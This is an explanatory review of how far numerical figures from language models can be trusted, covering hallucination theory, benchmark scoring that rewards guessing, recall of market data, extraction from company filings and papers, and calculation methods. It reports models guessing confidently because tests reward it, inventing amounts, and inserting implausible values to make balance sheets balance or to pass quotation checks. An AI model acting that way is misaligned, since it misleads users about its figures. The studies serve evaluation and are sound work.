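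Authors publicise their work, so most books and articles appear in the training text many times, yet models are known for making up references. Kalai and Vempala say their theorem explains neither these made-up references nor errors in arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues attribute the made-up references to the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. So a figure that appeared many times in the training text is more likely to be right than one that appeared once, but it can still be wrong.

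The bound also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask the kind of questions the text answers. These assumptions make it too low, if anything. *Innovation* (2026) notes that models also hallucinate in ways the framework leaves out, which would raise the total.

Some researchers go further and call hallucination inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI replies that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". The two claims are compatible if the proof counts "I don't know" as a failure to match the truth. OpenAI's definition, which doesn't count that answer as a hallucination, is more useful for judging figures, because "I don't know" doesn't mislead anyone.

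### Why later training leaves the guesses in

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to remove false statements, and they compare versions by their scores on standard tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday is then worth 1/365 of a point on average, more than the model gets for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors.

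They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty. The examiner picks a threshold t, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

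p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the expected score is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60 per cent sure | Expected score if 80 per cent sure |
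|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(OpenAI's 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. The *Nature* version has 3.)

Exams have long used such penalties. Some tests of language models have too, but usually without telling the model. The proposal is to state the rule in the question, in tests that developers already care about.

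### What the *Nature* version adds

The preprint made this proposal, and the *Nature* version tests it. When GPT-5-mini was told that wrong answers carried no penalty, it answered nearly every question instead of declining. Its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent, slightly above o4-mini's score under the same rule, and its error rate rose from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been right to decline.

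In another experiment, four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. On the ordinary test this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four. GPT-5, for example, fell from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have dropped the method. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

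Stating the rule was not enough. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75 per cent of the answers given were right. An investor who writes "answer only if you are 75 per cent sure" will probably get fewer answers, but fewer than three-quarters of them may be correct.

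### Objections to the grading argument

Training or instructions can make a model more likely to say "I don't know". GPT-5-mini declined 63.2 per cent of the questions under one instruction and 1.5 per cent under another. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that models guess because guessing is rewarded. It argues that a model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and staying silent, so incentives can change the style of an answer but not the need to produce one. The paper is right about the mechanism, but "I don't know" is also a series of tokens that a model can produce.

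Human ratings can also reward guessing, as test scores do. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, changing the tests would leave part of the incentive to guess in place.

Nobody knows how much of the problem the incentive accounts for, which is a more serious gap. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the theory names two causes, a model that cannot retrieve the fact and a reward for not admitting it, but does not separate them by experiment. The *Nature* results show that ordinary scoring would make a useful method look bad, but not that developers have rejected such methods for that reason. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a threshold, so tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use.

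### Which figures models remember

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured how well GPT-4o recalls economic and market data. They used a fixed version whose training data end in October 2023. In each test, they supplied no data and asked for the precise value of a quantity on a given date, such as the S&P 500 share index on a particular day, along with a confidence from 0 to 100. Most tests go back to 1990. For comparison, they also asked for figures from after the cutoff, which the model could not have memorized.

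| US figure requested | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 percentage points | 0.95 percentage points |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.6 per cent | 16.9 per cent |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.8 per cent | 20.5 per cent |
| Share price, largest fifth of companies | 3.2 per cent | 27.3 per cent |
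| Share price, smallest fifth of companies | 15.2 per cent | 97.8 per cent |

For share prices, the pre-cutoff column covers only 2014 to 2023, when recall was better. When the period is extended back to 1990, the average error was 11.3 per cent for the largest companies and 24.7 per cent for the smallest. The age of the data made an even bigger difference to recall of the monthly change in US payrolls. GPT-4o's average error was 66 per cent over the whole period, but from October 2014 it reproduced the published figures almost exactly.

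The model was not always more accurate for famous companies. Its average error was 0.4 per cent for Meta's share price but 36 per cent for Apple's, mostly because its prices for Apple were too low. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that older data are more diluted in the training text, and Apple's prices go back much further. Share splits may be another cause, since Apple split its shares several times in this period and Meta never did. Data services often restate old prices after a split, so the model may have given a real price that was adjusted differently from the one it was checked against.

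GPT-4o also kept giving figures for dates after its training cutoff. It gave a closing level for the S&P 500 on 292 of 354 trading days (82 per cent) and an unemployment rate for all 17 months. It declined more often when asked about small companies, refusing about two-thirds of requests for the share prices of companies in the smallest fifth. Its stated confidence was barely related to its errors.

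A close answer does not prove that the model remembered anything. When the question included the index's two previous closing levels, the average error for dates after the cutoff fell from 16.9 to 0.6 per cent, nearly as low as before the cutoff. But the model got the direction of the day's move right only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent before the cutoff. It was apparently giving figures close to those in the question. A model that remembers the outcome can also appear to have forecast it.

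The wording of a question may affect how often a model answers without knowing. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked Llama 3.3 whether a company's shares rose or fell on a given date, with "up", "down" and "unknown" as the possible answers. For 29 July 2020, when Kodak's shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 from the company's name and the date alone. For dates after its cutoff, the combined probability of "up" and "down" fell almost to zero. GPT-4o's instructions asked for a precise answer and did not offer "unknown". The models and questions differ, so this is weak evidence, but adding "or say unknown" to a request takes little effort.

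### Error rates in late 2026

Newer models remember more, and some are much better at declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, consists of hard questions about business, law, health, science and other subjects, which models answer from memory ("closed-book" testing). The table below compares two of the leading models with the four from the *Nature* experiment, which were tested on SimpleQA in February 2026 under ordinary instructions. All entries are rounded, and some are calculated from published scores, treating a net score as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

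| Test and model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partly answered (%) | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience: Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76 |
| AA-Omniscience: Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 93 |
| SimpleQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 72 |
| SimpleQA: GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 53 |
| SimpleQA: Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 51 |
| SimpleQA: Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 55 |

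The last column is the relevant one for someone who already has an answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but about a quarter of its answers were wrong, compared with about 7 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had lower accuracy and declined to answer more often. The two tests use different questions, so comparing their scores would be misleading.

Published "hallucination rates" are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has a rate of roughly two-thirds, although only 22 per cent of its responses were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4 per cent, but its net score was not among the top three, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right.

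Progress has been quick. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the original test in November 2025, the best models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong. Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy, and Gemini 4 Carbon now has a net score of 54 on the revised version.

Neither set of results separates numbers from names and other answers, so the best evidence here on figures alone is still GPT-4o's recall of market data. Current models probably do better, but there is no obvious reason why the gap between widely published and obscure figures would have closed.

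### Checking a remembered figure

The first thing to check is how widely the figure was published. A model will often be right about a national unemployment rate or the closing level of a major index, because these appear in thousands of texts. Marrowby's listing price appeared in a prospectus and a few news stories at most, so the investor can treat 240 pence as a lead but has little reason to rely on it.

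The next check is whether the figure could have changed since the model's cutoff, which developers usually publish. Marrowby's listing price is fixed, although a data service might restate it after a later share split. The number of factories may well have changed. A model can't remember figures for a period after its cutoff, but it may still supply one, as GPT-4o's answers about the S&P 500 show.

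Any figure that matters is worth looking up. Searching for the company's listing is better than searching for "240 pence", which might turn up the same number attached to something else. The investor should check the price, date, currency and class of share against the prospectus. For economic statistics, it also matters whether the figure is the first estimate or a later revision. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for the earliest published estimate of GDP growth, so checking those answers against today's revised series would make some correct answers look wrong.

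Asking the model where it got a figure does not verify it. A model without access to documents produces the reference the same way it produced the number, by continuing the text plausibly. OpenAI's researchers asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a title, a university and a year, but none got the title or year right. If asked for the source of the 240 pence figure, a model would probably name Marrowby's prospectus, whether or not it was in the training text, because prospectuses give listing prices. The prospectus may exist but give a different price.

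A model that can search the web may find the document and copy the price from it instead of giving one from memory. But OpenAI's researchers warn that the incentive to guess remains when a search finds nothing useful, so the investor still needs to open the link and check that the price is on the page.

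## Figures taken from a document

To give Marrowby's revenue of £412 million, the model only had to find the figure in the annual report and copy it. Current models rarely get the digits wrong when they copy. More often they copy a figure that belongs to something else. Suppose the report contains this table:

| £ million | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 412 | 386 |
| Operating profit | 31 | 28 |
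| Change in working capital | (9) | 4 |

A model asked for revenue in 2025 could take 31 from the wrong row or 386 from the wrong column. It could miss the "£ million" at the top and report £412 thousand. Accountants put negative numbers in brackets, so a model that copies (9) as 9 reports a cash outflow as an inflow. If the investor asks for online sales, which the report doesn't give, the model may make up a figure. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of models on US company filings, has separate error categories for units, periods, companies and metrics.

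### Right digits, wrong meaning

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) measured how often leading models make such mistakes. The researchers gave three models 540 questions about documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each model searched the documents, quoted the lines it needed, did any calculation and wrote a short report. The researchers then checked separately whether the digits matched the cited source and whether the figure described what the report claimed it did.

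The digits matched for about 99 per cent of the figures from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and 95 per cent of those from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table below gives the share of figures that had the right digits but the wrong meaning. (It includes correct calculations on the wrong inputs.)

| Subject of the question | Claude Opus 5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
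| Financial statements | 1.8 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Executives' deferred pay | 1.0 | 0.3 | 6.2 |
| Fund managers' shareholdings | 18.2 | 17.3 | 34.3 |
| All questions | 6.2 | 5.3 | 14.9 |

The models did worst when a question asked for the combined holding of several related firms. When asked how many Take-Two shares the Point72 group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The filing gives that figure for one firm in the group, but the whole group held 2,854,645. Marrowby's investor could run into a similar problem, because British annual reports usually contain one set of accounts for the whole group and another for the parent company alone.

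Other errors involved the wrong period or unit. DeepSeek took a Microsoft debt figure from a first-quarter report and gave it as the year-end figure. Claude read a column in dollars as thousands of dollars and turned $542 into "$0.54 million". Some documents make unit errors easy. Fund managers reported the value of their holdings in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and have reported it in dollars since, so the same digits mean a thousand times as much in an older filing.

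Some of these errors have causes other than misreading. The models saw only the passages their searches returned, and standard searches run by the researchers found all the necessary passages for only 57 per cent of the questions. The marking is uncertain too. Fixing faults in the scoring program raised the share of Claude's figures that passed the check on meaning from 71 to 94 per cent, with no change to its answers. A financial analyst who later reviewed a sample was slightly stricter than the corrected program.

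The digit check ignores minus signs, so the study measures dropped signs only indirectly. In the 350 cases where a model stated the direction of a change and passed the digit check, it had the direction wrong in 20, though all 20 failed the check on meaning.

A model can also copy one figure correctly and leave out others that the reader needs. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on extracts from English, French and Greek company reports. The models picked the right accounting concept for a set of marked figures at least 97 per cent of the time. But when they were given the concept and asked for every matching figure in the same extracts, they missed at least one in 27 to 42 per cent of the cases where they had recognised the concept. (The model with the highest rate ran out of output space on about a third of these tasks.) If the previous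 year's figure is missing, a model may guess it when calculating growth, even if this year's figure is correct.

### Requiring a quotation

An obvious safeguard is to make the model show where it found each figure. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested this on ten open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Organisations can run such models on their own machines, which matters for confidential documents.

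The test has 1,000 questions about 90 recent annual and quarterly reports from 45 large US companies. For each question, the model received three pages in random order. For 875 questions these were the page with the answer, a neighbouring page and a page chosen at random. For the other 125, none of the pages contained the figure.

The model had to give the value, its scale (such as millions), the page and the complete line containing the figure, copied word for word, or else answer "not found". A program then checked four things:

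1. The answer was in the required format.
2. The cited page was one of the three.
3. The quotation appeared on that page.
4. The value appeared in the quotation.

An answer counted as accurate only if it passed all four checks and matched the figure in the company's machine-readable data. The table shows six of the ten models. The last column is calculated from the published results and covers only the questions that had an answer.

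| Model | Accurate (%) | Said "not found" when the figure was absent (%) | Wrong, as a share of answers that passed every check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7 | 99.2 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4 | 89.6 | 15 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.4 | 77.6 | 18 |
| Phi-4 | 57.3 | 92.8 | 23 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3 | 100.0 | 22 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.1 | 96.8 | 32 |

These six models include the highest and lowest scores for both accuracy and abstention. The last column is the relevant one for an answer that comes with a verified quotation. Across all ten models, about 15 per cent of such answers were wrong, but the quotation made an answer much more trustworthy for Qwen3.5-9B than for Phi-4.

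Of the 944 wrong answers that passed every check, 57 per cent had the wrong scale or unit, 30 per cent came from another period or column of the right line, and 13 per cent were figures for the wrong item. The program can't catch a wrong scale or column, because the quotation is genuine and contains the digits. It doesn't grade signs either, since companies show negative values in different ways.

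Average accuracy was 79 per cent for current-period figures in the main financial statements but only 41 per cent for figures in running prose. Accuracy for business-segment and per-share figures was not much better than for prose.

Nandula also tried telling the model which check its answer had failed and letting it answer once more. This raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the checks, and it clearly increased that number for four models. A model can pass on the second attempt by finding a line that contains its wrong value.

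Letting the model reason in writing before answering worked better. All five ranked models that offer this gave fewer wrong answers that passed, with gpt-oss-20b's count falling from 112 to 56. Accuracy rose for four of the five but fell for Qwen3.5-9B, which often reached the length limit on its reasoning before answering.

The test is probably easier than the real task, because the model never has to search a 200-page report for the right page. An AI assistant, not a person, reviewed the quality of the questions. The results for financial statements in *NumTrace* suggest that larger models misread fewer figures, but a quotation leaves the same kinds of error undetected whichever model supplies it.

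### A genuine quotation with a wrong figure

One of Nandula's questions asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to 30 September 2025. Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate of the ten models, quoted this line from page 48:

> Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145

The model answered −2,874, in millions of dollars. The answer passed all four checks: it was in the right format, page 48 was one of the three pages, the line was on that page word for word, and the line contains 2,874. But the correct figure was 3,145. The model had reported a loss of about $2.9 billion instead of a gain of about $3.1 billion.

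The line names the item but not the columns, so a reader needs the column headings to tell the four figures apart. The model did not have to quote those headings or the unit, which a table usually gives only once, at the top (for example, "in millions"). Nandula therefore suggests a stronger check that would require the model to quote the column heading and the unit as well, and would verify how they relate to the figure. Nobody has yet tested this on the same questions.

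### Figures supplied where the source has none

Nandula asked ten models 125 questions each, 1,250 in total, whose answers were missing from the pages. The models correctly answered "not found" 1,168 times. In 73 of the remaining 82 cases, the model gave a figure that passed every check. Since the value had to appear in the quotation, these were real figures for something else. Requiring a quotation therefore makes it harder for a model to invent a figure outright, but it can also lead the model to give the nearest available number.

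In *NumTrace*, Claude and GPT declined to give about 17 to 18 per cent of the requested figures, while DeepSeek declined only 3 per cent and made more mistakes in the figures it gave.

Whether a model leaves a figure out depends on its training. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Xiaodong Li and Peiwei Liu studied fine-tuning, which is further training on a specialised set of examples. They trained one version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and another on the same kind of material plus 500 finance questions and 2,000 calculations. Each version then summarised 240 short texts, 160 synthetic and 80 from real annual reports. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, such as revenue in dollars.

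A program flagged every summary containing a currency amount that it could not trace to the text:

| Version of the model | All texts (%) | Texts without amounts (%) | Texts with amounts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| Trained on financial writing | 82.5 | 96.7 | 69.2 |
| Trained on writing, questions and calculations | 90.8 | 90.0 | 91.7 |

The abstract gives 98 per cent for the last version, but the tables consistently give 90.8. Even the original model's 5.4 per cent is too high, because nearly all of its flagged summaries had copied amounts correctly from real reports and the program wrongly counted them as inventions.

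The fine-tuned versions kept inserting stock phrases. The version trained on financial writing used "Operating cash flow of USD" in 97 per cent of its summaries, whatever the text was about, and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37 per cent. The version with the extra training used "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries. The original model used none of these phrases. Given an extract in which data-centre revenue had risen by 142 per cent, the original model repeated that figure. The version trained on financial writing left it out and reported revenue of $1.3 billion and growth of 13 per cent, neither of which was in the text. It had apparently learned that a financial summary contains revenue, growth and cash flow, and it supplied them whether or not the source did.

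#### Did the calculations make it worse?

Li and Liu conclude that training on calculations made the model invent figures more often. The version with this training had also seen 3,500 examples instead of 1,000, so they trained a control on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. The control's rate of invention was 64.6 per cent, lower than with 1,000 examples, which suggests that the larger number of examples did not cause the increase.

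On synthetic texts, however, the control got stuck repeating one sentence until it ran out of space, which left little room for invented amounts. Li and Liu accept that this makes the fall from 82.5 to 64.6 per cent unreliable. The gap between 64.6 and 90.8 per cent starts from the same artificially low figure, though they maintain that the repetition doesn't affect it. The control also can't separate the effect of the calculations from that of the 500 finance questions.

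The detailed results are also weak evidence that the extra training on calculations made things worse. With that training, the rate rose from 79 to 98 per cent on the synthetic texts but fell from 90 to 78 per cent on the 80 extracts from real reports. The evidence that financial writing taught this model to invent amounts is still strong.

#### Competence and restraint

Li and Liu distinguish numerical competence, the ability to calculate correctly, from what they call numerical discipline, the tendency to leave out amounts that the source doesn't support. A version of the model trained only on calculations answered 32 per cent of 50 financial problems to within 1 per cent of the correct figure, while the original model answered none that accurately. But the original model was better at leaving unsupported amounts out of its summaries.

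The study measured competence in one fine-tuned version and restraint in others, so it doesn't show how the two change together. The distinction is still useful, because a buyer can't tell from a high score on calculations whether a model will leave a figure blank when the source doesn't give it. Developers need to test that separately, with texts that lack the figure.

The study covers one small model, 240 texts and one set of largely synthetic training examples. Another set might have taught the model different phrases or fewer of them, so the study doesn't show that all financial fine-tuning has this effect. But Qian and colleagues also found that the four finance models they tested did worse than the general models they were built from on three of four tasks. A "finance" label is therefore no reason to trust a model's figures more.

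Larger general models also fill gaps, though apparently much less often. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 build the kind of spreadsheets bankers use to value companies. Finance professionals who graded ten of these tasks found both models good at extracting information from filings. But the models occasionally put unsupported or made-up values among valid ones, which makes the inventions hard to spot, and they often made a balance sheet balance by inserting an implausible amount. The study gives no rate for these inventions.

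### Extracting results from scientific papers

Researchers use language models to collect measurements from thousands of papers. A measurement is of little use without the material and conditions it belongs to. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 versions of five extraction tools, most of them based on language models. The tools searched 200 papers for band gaps, which indicate how much energy a material needs before it conducts electricity. People had found 220 band gap values in 37 of the papers.

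The researchers sorted the errors by type. One record could count under two types.

| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| The value is in the paper but is not a band gap | 461 |
| The material is in the paper, but without a band gap | 394 |
| The description of the material lacks necessary detail | 294 |
| The material or value is not in the paper at all | 265 |
| The value has lost a qualifier, such as "about" | 114 |
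| The unit is wrong | 40 |
| Two or more materials have each other's values | 14 |

Roughly a quarter of the tools' 1,126 wrong records contained something invented. Most of the others attached real information to the wrong thing or described it too loosely. The tools rarely just swapped one material for another, and much more often mistook some other quantity for a band gap.

The three versions that used Llama 2, an old model, distort these totals because they produced nearly two-thirds of the wrong records. Even so, the most precise tool was right only 53 per cent of the time, and none found more than 20 per cent of the values. These rates are out of date, but the types of error are still worth checking for.

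Price, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *HUGO-CS*, got much better results with a newer model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected experiments on cold spraying, which coats or builds metal parts by firing powder at a surface at supersonic speed. Their system sent the riskiest extractions to people for correction. To estimate the errors in the rest, the researchers picked 20 papers at random and extracted the data by hand, finding 80 experiments. The model had produced 77 records, of which 69 matched a real experiment, giving a precision of 90 per cent and a recall, or share of experiments found, of 86 per cent. Both figures apply only to the papers the system had rated less risky.

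Many of the eight unmatched records contained correct numbers. One paper reported both strength and hardness for each of six experiments, and the model split them into twelve records, so users of the data couldn't tell which strength went with which hardness. In another case it recorded results that the paper had summarised from earlier work, so anyone who treated them as new experiments would count the same measurements twice. Many of the missed experiments appeared only in charts, and the system could read only text.

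A reader can usually catch an invented value by searching the paper for it. Catching a value paired with the wrong material requires reading the sentence or table row that connects the two. Records that are grouped wrongly are harder still to spot, since each can be correct on its own. The simplest check is to compare the number of records with the number of experiments in the methods section.

### Checking a figure against its document

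A reader can make most of these errors easier to find by asking for the evidence along with the figure. For Marrowby, the investor might write:

> Give revenue for 2025. State the value, unit, period and page, and copy out the complete line and the column heading. If the report does not give the figure, answer "not found".

The investor can then check the answer in this order:

1. **Check the quotation.** A program can confirm that the line is on the cited page and contains the value. For a few figures, searching the document for the line does the same job.
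2. **Read the column heading.** The period should match the question, and a quarter is easy to confuse with the year to date.
3. **Find the unit.** It may be at the top of the table or on an earlier page. Nandula found 30 questions whose answer page did not state the unit at all.
4. **Look for a minus sign or brackets.** Neither of the studies of US filings checks signs properly, so their error rates are little guide here.
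5. **Check what the figure covers.** The line may refer to one division, the parent company or the whole group.

A program can do the first step for thousands of figures, but the other steps still need a person or a more elaborate program. Someone with little time should start with figures from prose, business segments and per-share data, where the small models did worst.

If a quotation fails the check, looking up the figure is better than asking the model again until a quotation passes. When Phi-4 retried 177 failed answers, 16 became wrong answers with valid quotations.

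A "not found" answer is a reason not to use a figure, but it may need checking too. The document may still contain the figure in a chart, under another name or on a page that the model never received.

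## Figures the model calculates

The model calculated that Marrowby's revenue grew by 6.7 per cent, from £386 million in 2024 to £412 million in 2025. A model can do this by writing the answer at once, writing out the steps first, or writing a short program for a computer to run. The method affects how likely the answer is to be right and how easily a reader can find any mistake.

### One percentage change, worked three ways

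Suppose a company's revenue falls from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion, a change of −9.44 per cent.

A model that answers immediately writes "−9.44" without showing any working. The minus sign comes first, so the model has to determine the direction before it has written any of the calculation, and it commits to the 9 before it reaches the 44. It has to do both a subtraction and a division internally while it writes a few tokens. An error can occur at any point, and a reader can't tell where from the final number.

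A model that writes out the steps produces something like this:

> 23.22 − 25.64 = −2.42
> −2.42 ÷ 25.64 = −0.0944
> −0.0944 × 100 = −9.44

The model can use each finished line when it writes the next, so it doesn't have to do the whole calculation in one line. It can still copy a figure wrongly or make a mistake in the division, and later lines will repeat the error. But a reader with a calculator can find the line with the mistake in seconds.

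A model that writes code might produce this:

```
old = 25.64
new = 23.22
print(round((new - old) / old * 100, 2))
```

The computer prints −9.44. Its division will be correct, but the figure will still be wrong if the model has swapped the two revenues or divided by the wrong one.

### Answering at once

Mistral-7B gave this change as +6.83 per cent. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 100 financial calculations, including this one. It told the models to reply with only the number, and accepted any answer within 1 per cent, or within 0.1, of the correct one.

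Mistral-7B gave a number every time and was right on 29 per cent of the problems. It solved 75 per cent of the earnings-per-share problems, which take a single division, but none of the problems on quarterly or yearly percentage changes, which also take a subtraction. Some of its errors would look reasonable in a report. It gave a gross margin of 42.63 per cent as 23.93 per cent, and a fall of 30.42 per cent as a rise of 31.48 per cent.

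Ministral 3 8B, a newer model of about the same size, solved 72 per cent of the problems. Whenever it got a change wrong, it had left out the minus sign, giving 11.30 instead of −11.30, for example. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, solved 49 of the first 50 problems. Its one error was an average over three quarters, which it gave as 24.71 instead of 24.05.

In the same comparison, Python, a programming language, scored 100 per cent. This was inevitable because Python also supplied the reference answers and the researchers had written the formulas themselves. The score therefore doesn't show that a model writing its own Python would have got every problem right.

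A calculation that starts from an invented number is unreliable even if the arithmetic is right. Rajpurohit and colleagues also asked Mistral-7B for the current share prices of ten large companies without giving it any market data. Its answers were off by 210 per cent on average, and none was within 5 per cent of the actual price. More than half of that average comes from Amazon, which the model put at $3,400 when the shares stood at $254.21. The model's prices for Amazon and Alphabet match prices from before the two companies split their shares. When given the live prices, the model copied all ten correctly.

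Small models can calculate without writing out steps if they have a built-in calculator. Dietz and Klakow added one to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which then got 98 to 99 per cent of basic arithmetic problems right on numbers of up to five digits, including the multiplications that GPT-4 had failed. Most models have no built-in calculator, so they depend on written steps or code.

### Writing out the steps

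Writing out the steps helps a model calculate, but it doesn't supply a formula that the model lacks. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,100 questions that required calculating a medical score, dose or measurement from a patient's notes. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 14 per cent right when it answered directly and 32 per cent when it reasoned in writing first. One worked example, which presumably showed how to apply the formula, raised this to 63 per cent.

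Questions that combine more values are also harder. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) blanked out figures in the management's commentary of annual reports that large US companies filed in 2024, then asked models to recover them from the tables and write out their reasoning. The results below are for models from mid-2025 and cover 300 figures that finance experts sorted by difficulty.

| Model | Look up one value (212 figures) | Compare one item across periods or categories (58) | Combine two items (22) | Combine three or more items (8) |
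|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 91% | 95% | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 93% | 82% | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 88% | 73% | 3 of 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 36% | 32% | 0 of 8 |

The steepest falls are in the last column, which is based on only eight figures. A larger set of 2,406 figures has only ten of the hardest kind, of which Gemini got nine right, Claude eight and GPT-4.1 three. That set probably overstates the models' accuracy, because the difficulty labels came from whichever models had answered correctly. The labelled figures add up to 20 fewer than the total, presumably because no model got the missing 20 right.

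Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.6 per cent across all kinds of question in the larger set, and the scores near zero belong to weaker models. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) wrongly cites these results as showing that top models fall from 95.6 per cent on simple lookups to near zero on calculations with many values.

In one example of how models fail the harder questions, the blanked-out figure was the amount a property fund paid for 90 per cent of a venture that bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90 per cent of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. They multiplied correctly but ignored the mortgage that covered most of the centre's price.

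Gemini 2.5 Pro found a table entry giving an 18.1 per cent share of the mortgage as $7.2 million, which put the whole mortgage at about $39.7 million. Subtracting that from the price left $22.4 million, and 90 per cent of this is $20.2 million, the figure in the report. (The mortgage works out nearer to $39.8 million, which would have given $20.1 million, so Gemini's rounding happened to help.)

A program that multiplied 62.1 by 0.9 would have printed 55.9 too.

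### Writing code

*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) measures how much code helps when everything else stays the same. Two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 answered the same 1,100 medical questions, which cover 55 formulas and scoring rules. Each model received the patient's note and the correct formula and inputs, then either did the arithmetic itself or wrote a program for a computer to run.

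| Model and method | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No valid answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, own arithmetic | 72.0 | 28.0 | 0 |
| 7B, code | 75.3 | 18.0 | 6.7 |
| 32B, own arithmetic | 83.5 | 16.5 | 0 |
| 32B, code | 90.5 | 8.8 | 0.7 |

The smaller model's three-point gain in accuracy could be chance. But code also cut its wrong answers from 28 to 18 per cent, partly because some of its programs produced no answer. That helps a reader, who can see when a program has crashed but not when a number is wrong. Code doesn't suit every small model, though. Mistral-7B got 31 per cent right with code and 39 per cent with its own arithmetic.

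When the researchers withheld the formula and the inputs, accuracy with code fell to 28 per cent for the 7B model and 45 per cent for the 32B model. They withheld both at once, so the fall doesn't show which mattered more. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) added only the formula to the question, and the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 52 to 82 per cent. The model could run Python in both cases.

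Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a program for each of the 55 formulas in advance, and used a trained version of Qwen3-8B to pick the inputs out of each patient's note. The programs GPT-5.5 wrote directly were right in 74 per cent of cases, even with perfect inputs. Accuracy rose to 95 per cent when the system first looked up each rule online and then tested each program on eight known cases. With Qwen3-8B picking the inputs, the whole system got 87 per cent right.

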